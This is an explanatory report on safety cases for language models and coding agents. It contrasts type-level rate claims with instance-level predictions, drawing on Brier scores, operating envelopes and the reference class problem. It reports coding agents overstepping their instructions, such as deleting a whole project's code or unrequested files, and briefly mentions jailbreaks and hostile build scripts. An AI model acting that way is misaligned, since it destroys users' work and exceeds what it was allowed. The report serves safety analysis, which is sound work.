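# Type-level and instance-level predictions of AI behaviour in safety cases

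## Safety cases, tests and the behaviour of language models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers, governments and academics have been trying to adapt the method to language models. A safety case for a language model depends on predicting what the model will do. Type-level predictions are about a kind of behaviour across many situations, including how common it is. Instance-level predictions are about what the model will do in one particular situation. A developer may have good grounds for one kind of prediction and almost none for the other.

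### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Under the older approach, compliance, an authority set design rules and manufacturers followed them. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on compliance because the rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Under the safety case approach, a system is instead considered unsafe until its developer produces a convincing argument that it is safe.

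Writers on AI often take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, quotes it. The standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated environment. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

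Buhl and colleagues illustrate the parts of a safety case with a sketch for an imaginary AI system. The main claim, which they call an objective, is that in any year the probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The objective has to be about an outcome, so "We tested the system with the best available methods" would not qualify, because it describes a process. The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried, and it breaks down into smaller claims that the system lacks particular dangerous abilities. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people whose job is to make the system fail) and a forecast of how much later improvements might add to the system's abilities. The sketch also specifies how the system is used and in what environment. Anyone with a free account can use the model,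 a second AI monitors for misuse, and the case allows for one year of expected improvement in the software around the model. Past that point, the developer must write a new case.

People skip the argument more easily than the other parts of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect them. A test score supports such a claim only if there is some reason to think the tests resemble the attacks that matter.

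ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own projects, ranks arguments by strength. Deductive arguments come first, since their conclusion is already implicit in the evidence. Inductive arguments, whose conclusions extend beyond the evidence, come second. Judgmental arguments, which rely on expert testimony or custom, come last. An argument from tests of a language model to its behaviour in use is inductive at best, because users will bring situations that the tests did not cover. Under the guidance, people should also keep trying to refute a safety case for as long as the system is in service, and revise it when the system's role or surroundings change.

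Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Engineers trust an aircraft because decisions throughout its design reduced the chance of harm, and flight tests are only one step among many. In AI safety cases, according to Feakins and colleagues, developers mostly argue that they looked for problems at release and found none. The criticism has force, but part of the difference comes from how language models are made. Training adjusts vast numbers of internal connection strengths until the outputs look right, so a developer can point to few design decisions that settle what the model will do in a given circumstance. Developers therefore have to rely on tests for much of the evidence that design provides in other fields.

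### From an input to a behaviour

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one token from that distribution, and the chosen token joins the text from which the model computes the next distribution. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $n$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

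$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 about 67% and 33%. At temperature 0 the sampler always picks the most likely token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can give different results on different runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a study of code generation, points out that the results sometimes differ only in a variable name and sometimes use entirely different algorithms.

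Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses varied because the server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which its chips add up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. When the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the model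 ran more slowly.

Engineers can make a model repeatable, which lets them reproduce an output after the fact. To learn the output beforehand, they would still have to run the model on exactly that input, and changing one word of a prompt makes it a new input. In ordinary use, the settings allow outputs to vary, so a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour only with some probability.

### What an agent adds

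An agent is a language model with tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for programming work. A user opens a session in a project folder and types a task. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run a command. A program called the harness carries out the call on the user's machine and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. One session can include hundreds of these rounds.

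Each round adds to the text that the model conditions on, so a small early difference can grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran several combinations of model and harness ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up following different strategies. Setting the temperature to 0 did not prevent this.

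One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points between passes through the benchmark. Given five attempts at each task, however, it succeeded at least once on 52.9% of tasks and all five times on just 15.5%. Its overall score was therefore fairly steady, even though it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for roughly 37% of the tasks.

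The environment also varies, so a command that is harmless in one folder can be destructive in another. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine build command that runs a hostile script hidden in someone else's code. In long sessions, the harness may compress the earlier conversation to save space, which can remove the user's instructions.

### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

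In a behavioural evaluation, researchers run a model or an agent on a set of inputs and score what it does against a rule, usually to produce a rate. For example, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gave coding agents programming tasks and counted both completed tasks and overstepped boundaries. Agents that appeared to complete their tasks made unintended changes to the code in up to 59.33% of cases. When asked to delete an irrelevant file, some deleted the wrong one without checking which files depended on which. A test that scored only task completion would have missed these errors. The same models also behaved very differently in different harnesses, so a rate measured in one harness may not hold in another.

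A capability evaluation tests what a system can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or may have it but not have shown it. A propensity, by contrast, is what a system *tends* to do, as Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) put it in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define misalignment as a propensity too: an AI's tendency to put its abilities to uses that go against what people intend or value, or against their norms.

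Which of the two a safety case needs depends on its argument. If a model cannot do the harmful thing, its tendencies hardly matter, and Buhl and colleagues based their sketch on such an inability. In its 2024 plans for safety cases, AISI judged that inability arguments were enough for certain severe risks from the models of the time, and expected that much more capable models might need other arguments and evidence. Inability arguments were never available for many everyday harms, because a model often needs the same abilities to do its job well, as a coding agent needs to be able to delete files.

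Propensities are also awkward to measure. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, more ability always helps: the probability of success on a task is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ a number for how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that tendencies do not work like this, because one can have too much of them as well as too little. They replace the single threshold $b$ with a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$ and make success proportional to

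$$\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

which is high inside the band and falls away on both sides. Readiness to delete fits the picture. Asked to clear out an old project, an agent with too little of it leaves the job undone, and one with too much takes files that are still in use. The right amount also differs from task to task, which is why Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distrust the usual practice of summing up a tendency in one average. Such an average shifts with the mixture of situations that the testers happened to choose, and it can confuse a bad tendency with a lack of skill.

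### A coding agent in a million sessions

Suppose people use a coding agent in one million sessions a month, and it sometimes deletes files it was not asked to delete. Real coding agents have done this. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 207 involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and deletion was the operation in 39% of those whose operation was known. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to remove a file named "~" but did not mark the character as a plain name, so it erased the user's home directory, for which "~" is the standard abbreviation. The first agent went beyond its instructions and the second made a mistake in carrying them out, so a count of unwanted deletions will combine a tendency to exceed instructions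 with errors in following them.

Counting outcomes that the user did not ask for requires a rule for what "not asked" means, since users seldom list every file. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful outcomes from coding agents, offers a usable one. An outcome is unintended if the user did not explicitly request it, a careful and competent agent could have finished the task without it, it breaks a normal expectation about safety or context, and it happened because the agent misread or overstretched its instructions. For example, a request can cover deleting the temporary files that a job has generated, but it does not cover deleting somebody else's files from the same folder.

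The company that runs the agent and a regulator both need to know how often this will happen. If the true rate were one session in 10,000, a figure assumed here only for the arithmetic, the company should expect about 100 such sessions a month, and it could decide whether that is tolerable and how many backups to keep. Nobody can calculate the rate from the 290 reports, because the number of sessions that went by without a report is unknown. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) starts from 20,574 real sessions and puts overreach by the agent at 10.20% of the episodes in which agent and developer were already at odds. That percentage doesn't give the rate either, because it isn't a share of all sessions and much of the overreach consists of code that nobody wanted.

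A programmer with a week of unsaved work in the folder wants to know, before she starts the agent, whether it will happen in this session. Whoever worked out the figure of 100 a month has not seen her project or her request. Since the agent samples its actions, even someone who had studied both closely might be able to give her only a probability.

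## What type-level and instance-level claims say

The company that runs the coding agent and the programmer who is about to start it both want to know the chance of an unwanted deletion, but they mean different chances. Some notation makes the difference exact. Let $x$ be a situation, meaning everything a run starts from: the request, the files in the folder, the tools, the harness and the sampling settings. Let $B$ be a behaviour, with a rule for deciding whether a run shows it. The elicitation probability $p(x)$ is the probability that one run in situation $x$ shows $B$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define it for a single query to a language model as

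$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim M(x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{B(o) = 1\}\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the distribution of outputs that the model produces for $x$, and the term in brackets is 1 if the output $o$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. For an agent, $o$ is the whole session, including whatever the tools return. A tester can estimate $p(x)$ by running the same situation many times and counting.

Let $D$ be the deployment distribution, the mix of situations that the agent will meet in real use. The failure rate is the average of $p(x)$ over that mix:

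$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)]$$

It is also the share of sessions that the company should expect to go wrong.

An instance-level claim bounds $p(x)$ for a single $x$. A type-level claim covers a whole class $X$ of situations and takes one of three forms: a claim about which kinds of behaviour occur, a claim about how often they occur, or a claim that they never occur.

| Claim | Formally | Example |
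|---|---|---|
| Kind (type-level) | $p(x) > 0$ for some $x$ in $X$ | The agent sometimes deletes files that nobody asked it to delete. |
| Rate (type-level) | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)] \le \varepsilon$ | It does so in at most one session in 10,000. |
| Universal (type-level) | $p(x) = 0$ for every $x$ in $X$ | It never does so in a folder that has a backup. |
| Instance-level | $p(x_0) \le \delta$ for a given $x_0$ | In this session, on this folder, the chance is below one in 1,000. |

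Only the universal claim, that $p(x)$ is zero throughout a class, determines $p(x)$ for every situation in the class. A rate claim allows $p(x)$ to be 1 in some situations, provided they are rare enough. Conversely, someone who knew $D$ and the value of $p(x)$ for every situation could calculate the rate by averaging.

The universal claim, that the agent never deletes the wrong file, is the negation of the kind claim, that it sometimes does. A single run in which it deletes the wrong file proves the kind claim and refutes the universal one. Even a million runs without such a deletion do not prove the universal claim, because the next situation may differ from all of them.

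Safety cases have no established names for the two levels. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2023; journal version January 2026) contrasts the "instance level" with the "batch level", and other papers use "aggregate". Both "batch" and "aggregate" suit claims about how often a behaviour occurs, but fit badly with claims that it occurs at all or never occurs. This report uses "type-level", a term from philosophy that covers all three kinds of claim.

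### Types, tokens and exceptions

In 1906 the philosopher C. S. Peirce observed that a printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the", although English has only one word "the". The word is a type, and each printed occurrence is a token, which Peirce also called an instance of the type. "Instance" is the better term for language models, because "token" already means a piece of text in that field.

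Some claims are true of a type but not of any of its tokens, or instances. Liebesman's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Types and Tokens* gives the example that "the" is the most commonly used word in English, though no single printed "the" is commonly used. Similarly, a coding agent may delete the wrong files in one session in 10,000, but no single session has that rate, because each session either deletes the wrong files or doesn't.

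Liebesman also discusses generic sentences, such as "Dogs bark", which is true even though basenjis don't bark. A generic sentence has no word like "all" or "most" to specify how many exceptions it allows. "The agent asks before it deletes anything" could be a generic, which would still be true if the agent occasionally deleted something without asking, or a universal claim, which a single such deletion would make false. Two readers of a safety case can therefore agree with that sentence but disagree about what the developer has promised.

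### What else a prediction has to specify

How many situations a prediction covers is separate from how precisely it describes the behaviour. Thinking Machines collected 80 different answers to one prompt about Richard Feynman, and all of them put his birthplace in New York. A forecaster could have predicted that detail correctly for every answer without knowing the wording.

Agents show a similar pattern in their actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task. Repeated runs of a task tended to use the same kinds of action in similar proportions but in different orders, a pattern they call "what but not when". It may therefore be safe to claim that an agent will edit files in this session, but not to claim what its fourth command will be.

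Predicting one run also differs from predicting many runs of the same situation. If $p(x)$ is 0.3, about three in ten repetitions of the session would end in a deletion. But the programmer will start the session only once, and the best forecast she can have beforehand is a 30% chance of deletion.

Failures are easier to predict once there is output to examine. Zhou and colleagues distinguish anticipative predictors, which work before the system runs, from reactive ones, which use the output before anyone acts on it. For example, a filter that reads a command to erase the home directory does not have to forecast that command. In a session of several hundred tool calls, a reactive predictor has several hundred chances to intervene. Anyone who reports that failures are predictable should therefore also report when they could be predicted. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, asked each agent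 to rate its confidence after it had finished the task. An agent could do well on that measure by recognising that it had failed, yet give its user no warning at the start.

### The Predictable AI framework

Zhou and colleagues propose predicting measurable outcomes, which they call validity indicators, instead of outputs. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will arrive safely, not every turn it will take. Correctness and safety are the obvious indicators, but fairness, energy use or response time could also be used.

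In the framework, a setting is a distribution $\mathcal{E}$ over combinations of an instance $i$, a system $s$ and a user $u$. A predictor takes such a combination and returns a probability $\hat{p}$ that the outcome $V$ will be acceptable. If "acceptable" means that the unwanted behaviour does not occur, the predictor estimates $1 - p(x)$. The granularity of a prediction is how much it averages over instances, systems or users.

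The paper's main illustration is a set of six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. It is adapted from *Not a Number* (Burnell et al., 2022), which found that AI agents with the same average performance can succeed and fail on quite different tasks. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy it is, and that of cars C and D on both. The success of cars E and F follows no simple function of fog and bends. A passenger of car A can look at a map and decide to take the train, but a passenger of car F knows little beyond the 62.5% average.

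To turn this into a measurement, Zhou and colleagues define the unpredictability of a setting as the lowest expected score that any predictor in a limited family can reach:

$$U = \min_{\hat{p} \in F}\; \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat{p}(i,s,u),\, v)\big]$$

Here $F$ is a family of predictors with a limited budget, and $S$ is a penalty that compares each forecast with the outcome $v$, so lower is better. The average is over the combinations in $\mathcal{E}$ and the outcomes they produce. The budget may limit computation, data, the number of features a predictor can use, or the information available to it. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such predictors (which it calls assessors), gives the example of an assessor that is not allowed to see the model's output. Cars C and D are hard to predict with a budget of one feature but easy with two.

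Unpredictability in this sense depends on the AI system, the situations, the chosen indicator, and who is predicting and with what means. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the earlier version of the paper, adds that some things look unpredictable only until somebody finds the pattern. So when a safety case calls a model's failures unpredictable, the claim partly reflects how hard people have looked for a pattern.

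A predictable system is not necessarily a good one. Zhou and colleagues imagine software that sorts consumer complaints into five departments. A version that always picks a wrong department is useless but perfectly predictable. In this example, they measure predictability as the chance that the best predictor correctly predicts whether the software will get a complaint right. They put it at 20% for a version that picks departments at random, but by their definition it should be 80%, because a predictor that always predicts an error will be right about four complaints in five. That predictor would still not help anyone tell which complaints the software will get right. When one outcome is much more common than the other, the number of correct predictions is not very informative, and scoring the predicted probabilities works better.

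### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed such a score in 1950, for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the event:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

$f_t$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the weather.

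The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. For an event of probability $p$, that best score is $p(1-p)$, which need not be zero. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, for example, a forecaster who knows this should say 70% and will score $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$ on average. Further study of the coin will not lower that score. Someone who forecasts 62.5% for every journey of the six cars scores about 0.234 on average for each car, but a better-informed forecaster can get further below that for some cars than for others.

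### Two agents with the same failure rate

Suppose there are two versions of the coding agent. Model A has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong files in every session. Model B is certain to delete the wrong files in 1% of sessions and never does in the rest. Both have a failure rate of 1%, so the company should expect 10,000 bad sessions in a month of a million, whichever version it runs.

For Model A, the best forecast is 1% every time, and it scores

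$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.01)^2 + 0.99 \times (0 - 0.01)^2 = 0.0099$$

For Model B, the best score depends on what the forecaster can recognise beforehand. If the agent fails exactly when the folder contains a file named "~", the forecaster can predict failure at 100% for those sessions and 0% for all others, and will score 0. If nothing marks out the bad sessions in advance, the best forecast is again 1% every time and the score is again 0.0099. A partial warning sign gives a score between these two. Suppose 2% of sessions have a folder with some feature, half of those sessions are bad, and no other sessions are. The best forecast is then 50% for sessions with the feature and 0% for the rest, which scores $0.02 \times 0.25 = 0.005$.

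These numbers follow from one identity. A forecaster who knows only the rate can score $r(1-r)$ at best. One who knows $p(x)$ in every situation can score

$$\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1 - p(x))] = r(1-r) - \mathrm{Var}(p(x))$$

so knowledge of the individual situation is worth exactly the variance of $p(x)$, a measure of how much situations differ. Under Model A they do not differ and the variance is zero. Under Model B the variance is 0.0099, the whole of the score. Statisticians call the uncertainty that would remain even with full knowledge of $p(x)$ aleatoric, and the part that comes from ignorance epistemic. The programmer's uncertainty about Model A is aleatoric, and research on her folder will not help her. Her uncertainty about Model B is entirely epistemic, even if nobody has yet found the sign that would remove it.

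Zhou and colleagues give Brier scores (lower is better) from Burnell's study of the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents had to find their way to rewards. Forecasting the overall success rate for every attempt scored 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding three features of the task, such as the size of the reward and its distance, lowered it to 0.154. Most of the improvement came from knowing which agent was running, and much of the uncertainty remained.

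Testers who run each of many sessions once cannot tell Model A from Model B, because both will fail in about 1% of sessions. Rabanser and colleagues object to plain accuracy scores for this reason, since they don't distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Testers can tell the two models apart by rerunning a situation that led to a failure, because Model B will certainly fail again, while Model A will fail again with a probability of 1%.

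The choice of measure matters here because many measures give scores that are close together when failures are rare. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate on repeated runs of one task. Given enough runs, Model B would score 1 and Model A 0.96, which looks like a small difference. If both models failed half the time, B would still score 1 but A would score 0. The Brier score has the same weakness. A forecaster who says 0% for every session of Model A, and so never warns of a failure, scores 0.01, while the best possible score is 0.0099. A Brier score for rare failures is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a forecaster who knows only the failure rate.

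Even among type-level quantities, the two models agree on some and differ on others. Jones and colleagues define three. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure across $n$ queries:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p(x_i)\big)$$

The probability that the behaviour occurs at least once in 100 sessions is about 63% for either model, before anyone knows which sessions will come up. Worst-query risk is the highest $p(x)$ among the queries. It is 1% for Model A however many sessions there are, and 100% for Model B if they include a bad session. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries for which $p(x)$ exceeds some threshold. At a 50% threshold, it is zero for Model A and 1% for Model B.

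Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case sets a limit on aggregate risk. The chance that the system causes 1,000 or more deaths in a year must be below one in ten million. If a single session could cause such an event, and the system ran in 12 million sessions a year, the average of $p(x)$ would have to stay below about one in 120 trillion. A small aggregate risk over a year is therefore a far stronger claim than a small rate per session, though both are type-level.

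### The operating envelope

If somebody can recognise the sessions in which Model B fails, the company can keep the agent out of them. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which they predict acceptable results the "validity envelope". A plainer name is the operating envelope. They define it as the largest part $\mathcal{E}'$ of the distribution that meets two requirements:

$$\mathbb{V}(\hat{p}, \mathcal{E}') \ge \omega \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}'}\big[S(\hat{p}, v)\big] \le \sigma$$

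Within the envelope, the average validity $\mathbb{V}$ must be at least a set level $\omega$, and the predictor's average penalty must be at most $\sigma$.

Suppose the company wants 99.9% of sessions to go well. If a predictor can recognise Model B's bad sessions, Model B has an envelope that covers 99% of all sessions and contains no failures. Model A has no envelope at that level, because each of its sessions carries the same 1% risk. Without such a predictor, Model B has none either, because nobody can tell its good sessions from its bad ones. An envelope therefore depends on both the system and the predictor, and a better predictor can enlarge it without any change to the system.

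Zhou and colleagues conclude that AI developers should put predictability ahead of performance. The case for this is good when people can act on a warning without losing much. With the partial warning sign, refusing to run Model B in the 2% of folders that have the feature would prevent every failure, and would turn away 1% of sessions that would have gone well. The case is weaker when people can't refuse. A programmer who must have her project cleaned up today gains more from a lower $p(x)$ than from an accurate estimate of a high one.

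Both requirements in the definition are averages, so an envelope with $\omega = 0.999$ may still contain a rare situation in which the agent always fails. The claim that an agent is safe within its envelope is therefore a type-level claim about a smaller class of sessions, with a rule for checking whether a session belongs to it. The programmer can apply this rule to her own session, which she could not do with the company-wide rate. How much she then knows about her session depends on how similar the sessions inside the envelope are.

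### Three hard cases

A claim about one user's sessions is type-level, even though it concerns an individual. Zhou and colleagues fix the system and a single user, Alice, which leaves the distribution of requests she makes. Her failure rate is the average of $p(x)$ over that distribution. Under Model A it is 1%, like everyone's. Under Model B it could be zero if she never creates the conditions for failure, or 100% if she creates them every day, and either is compatible with the company-wide rate of 1%. Even an accurate rate for Alice doesn't determine what will happen on Tuesday, when she opens a kind of folder she has never worked in. She also belongs to other groups with their own rates, such as people who use her programming language, which is the reference class problem.

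A claim about one prompt run a million times in the same situation is instance-level, despite the large number of runs. A million runs give an excellent estimate of $p(x)$. If the true value is 1%, the estimate will usually be within 0.02 percentage points of it. The estimate applies only to that situation and guarantees nothing about a prompt with one word changed. Repetition does make small probabilities matter, though. If $p(x)$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million runs is about 63%. If a million people type "clean up this project", each in a different folder, the situations differ even though the words are the same, so a claim about how often the agent goes wrong is a rate claim.

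The claim "It will never do this" is incomplete until the speaker specifies which situations it covers. If it covers one session, it is an instance-level claim that $p(x) = 0$. If it covers every session, it is a universal claim, which even a failure rate of exactly zero would not establish. The failure rate is an average over $D$, so a rate of zero implies $p(x) = 0$ only for situations to which $D$ gives some weight, which leaves out situations the agent was never expected to meet.

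A claim that a language model by itself will never produce some output is seldom literally true. The usual way of computing token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so a token is impossible only if the sampler discards it as too unlikely. Jones and colleagues found that many of their queries had elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. A prompt that the model refused on most runs could still produce useful instructions on another.

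Developers can more easily defend a claim of "never" if it covers the whole system and relies on something outside the model. If an agent's harness gives it read-only access to a folder and works as designed, the agent cannot delete the files in it, whatever the model outputs. The strength of the claim depends on the exact restriction. In Zhong and colleagues' example, a build command runs a hostile script from someone else's code, and blocking only the delete command would not prevent that.

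People who say "never" often mean "too rarely to worry about". That is a claim about a rate, so it needs a number. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target for aircraft of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

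## Why a reliable rate does not settle a single case

Suppose the company has tested its coding agent well enough to know that at most one session in 10,000 ends in an unwanted deletion. It may then tell the programmer that the risk in her session is at most one in 10,000, reasoning as follows:

1. The failure rate over the deployment distribution $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. This session comes from $D$.
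3. Therefore the chance of failure in this session is at most $\varepsilon$.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. For a session drawn at random from $D$ and not yet inspected, the chance of failure is at most $\varepsilon$, because it is the average of $p(x)$ over $D$. The conclusion, however, is about one known session $x_0$, and $p(x_0)$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The conclusion happens to be true under Model A, where every session carries the same risk, but under Model B it is false for the few sessions that are certain to fail, where people most need a warning.

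A rate does limit how many sessions can be dangerous. By Markov's inequality, at most $1/k$ of sessions can have $p(x) \geq k\varepsilon$. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, at most 1% of sessions can carry a risk of 1% or more, and at most one in 10,000 can be certain to fail. The programmer can't tell from the rate whether her session is one of the dangerous ones.

She does know other things about her session. Suppose she is working on a Python project, and her folder contains a symbolic link, an entry that points to a folder somewhere else. An agent that clears out the link carelessly may delete the files in the other folder. With invented numbers, a month of sessions might look like this:

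| Class | Sessions | Expected deletions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Python projects | 200,000 | 2 | 0.001% |
| Folders with a symbolic link | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Python projects with a symbolic link | 10 | 0 to 2 | 0% to 20% |

The company could quote her a risk of 0.01%, 0.001% or 2%, and each would be accurate for the class it came from. The risk in sessions that match hers in both respects could be anything up to 20%, because those ten sessions could include neither, one or both of the two deletions expected in Python projects. None of the three rates bounds this risk, however precisely it is measured.

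### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases from which someone takes a probability for a single case. John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked whether to recommend it to John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis.

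Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule works when one class lies inside another. When two classes only partly overlap, neither is narrower, and their overlap may be too small for reliable statistics, as with the ten Python sessions.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate overlapping reference classes with a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only ten of whom paid. Ten of those attending were former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians, and Roth and Tolbert ask on what basis anyone could prefer one class to another. The percentages provide no basis, but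 knowing how the classes overlap can settle whether Alfred paid, and the head counts reveal enough about the overlap to do so, apparently by accident. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so somebody who paid must belong to both groups. Alfred is the only person who does, so he paid.

Wesley Salmon's answer was to look for a homogeneous class, one that nobody can divide further in a way that changes the rate. Model A's sessions form such a class, so the overall rate is right for each of them. But testers cannot show that a class is homogeneous from any finite set of results, because some division they have not tried might still change the rate.

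Doctors and insurers use statistical models that weigh many features at once, so they have to choose which features to include instead of choosing a reference class. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviewed such models in medicine and found that valid ones can give very different risk estimates for the same patient.

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects all the main accounts of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If so, it doesn't arise only from treating probabilities as frequencies, which a single case lacks. The programmer can adopt a degree of belief about her session, but if she wants it to reflect the evidence, she still has to decide which evidence counts, and that again means choosing among classes. *Reference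 Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise identifies the real problem as working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

### Individual risk

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) surveyed attempts to derive an individual's risk from a group's frequency and found none fully satisfactory. One of his examples is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can match Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits and use their death rate. Adding more details may change the rate, and it shrinks the group until only Sam is left. Nobody has much evidence that the rate would stabilise before that point.

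Dawid then started from probabilities for individual cases, produced by any method, and asked how far the outcomes can show whether they are right. A weak test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes this test, and so does one who predicts each day's weather correctly with certainty. A stricter test makes the comparison on subsets, such as the odd-numbered days, where the 50% forecaster fails because it rains on all of them or none. The strictest test uses every subset that someone could pick out from the information available before the forecast. If two forecasters with the same information both pass that test, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases grows without limit.

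This comes close to determining individual risks from group frequencies, but only in the limit. A forecaster could change the figures for any finite number of cases, including the programmer's, and still pass. No method guarantees a pass whatever the outcomes. The right forecasts also depend on the forecaster's information, so someone who knows the wind speed should give different probabilities of rain from someone who doesn't. In practice, Dawid advises judging forecasters by their record on well-chosen subsets of cases. He also suggests that forecasters may do better using only a few features of each case, because such forecasts are easier to match to the frequencies.

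Dawid believes that objective individual risks do not exist. Sam can't live the same year twice, but a tester can restore an agent's folder and run the same session a thousand times, with no memory carried over between runs. This makes $p(x)$ measurable for the agent, but the value still depends on how much of the situation $x$ describes. If $x$ also fixed the sampler's random draws and the load on the server, the session would end the same way every time, and $p(x)$ would be 0 or 1.

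Repeated runs help the programmer only if somebody makes them on a copy of her folder before she starts. A developer who writes a safety case before release has never seen her folder, so they have to estimate her risk from other sessions, which still means choosing a reference class.

### Coverage on average and coverage in each case

Statisticians have proved theorems about the gap between an average guarantee and an individual one. The theorems concern prediction sets. Instead of a single predicted outcome, a method gives a set of outcomes that should contain the true one, such as "between 28 and 52 files changed". Write $C(x)$ for the set it gives in situation $x$, and $Y$ for the true outcome. The method has marginal coverage of 90% if

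$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 0.9$$

on average over situations, and conditional coverage of 90% if

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 0.9$$

for almost every single $x$. Marginal coverage is a type-level guarantee and conditional coverage an instance-level one.

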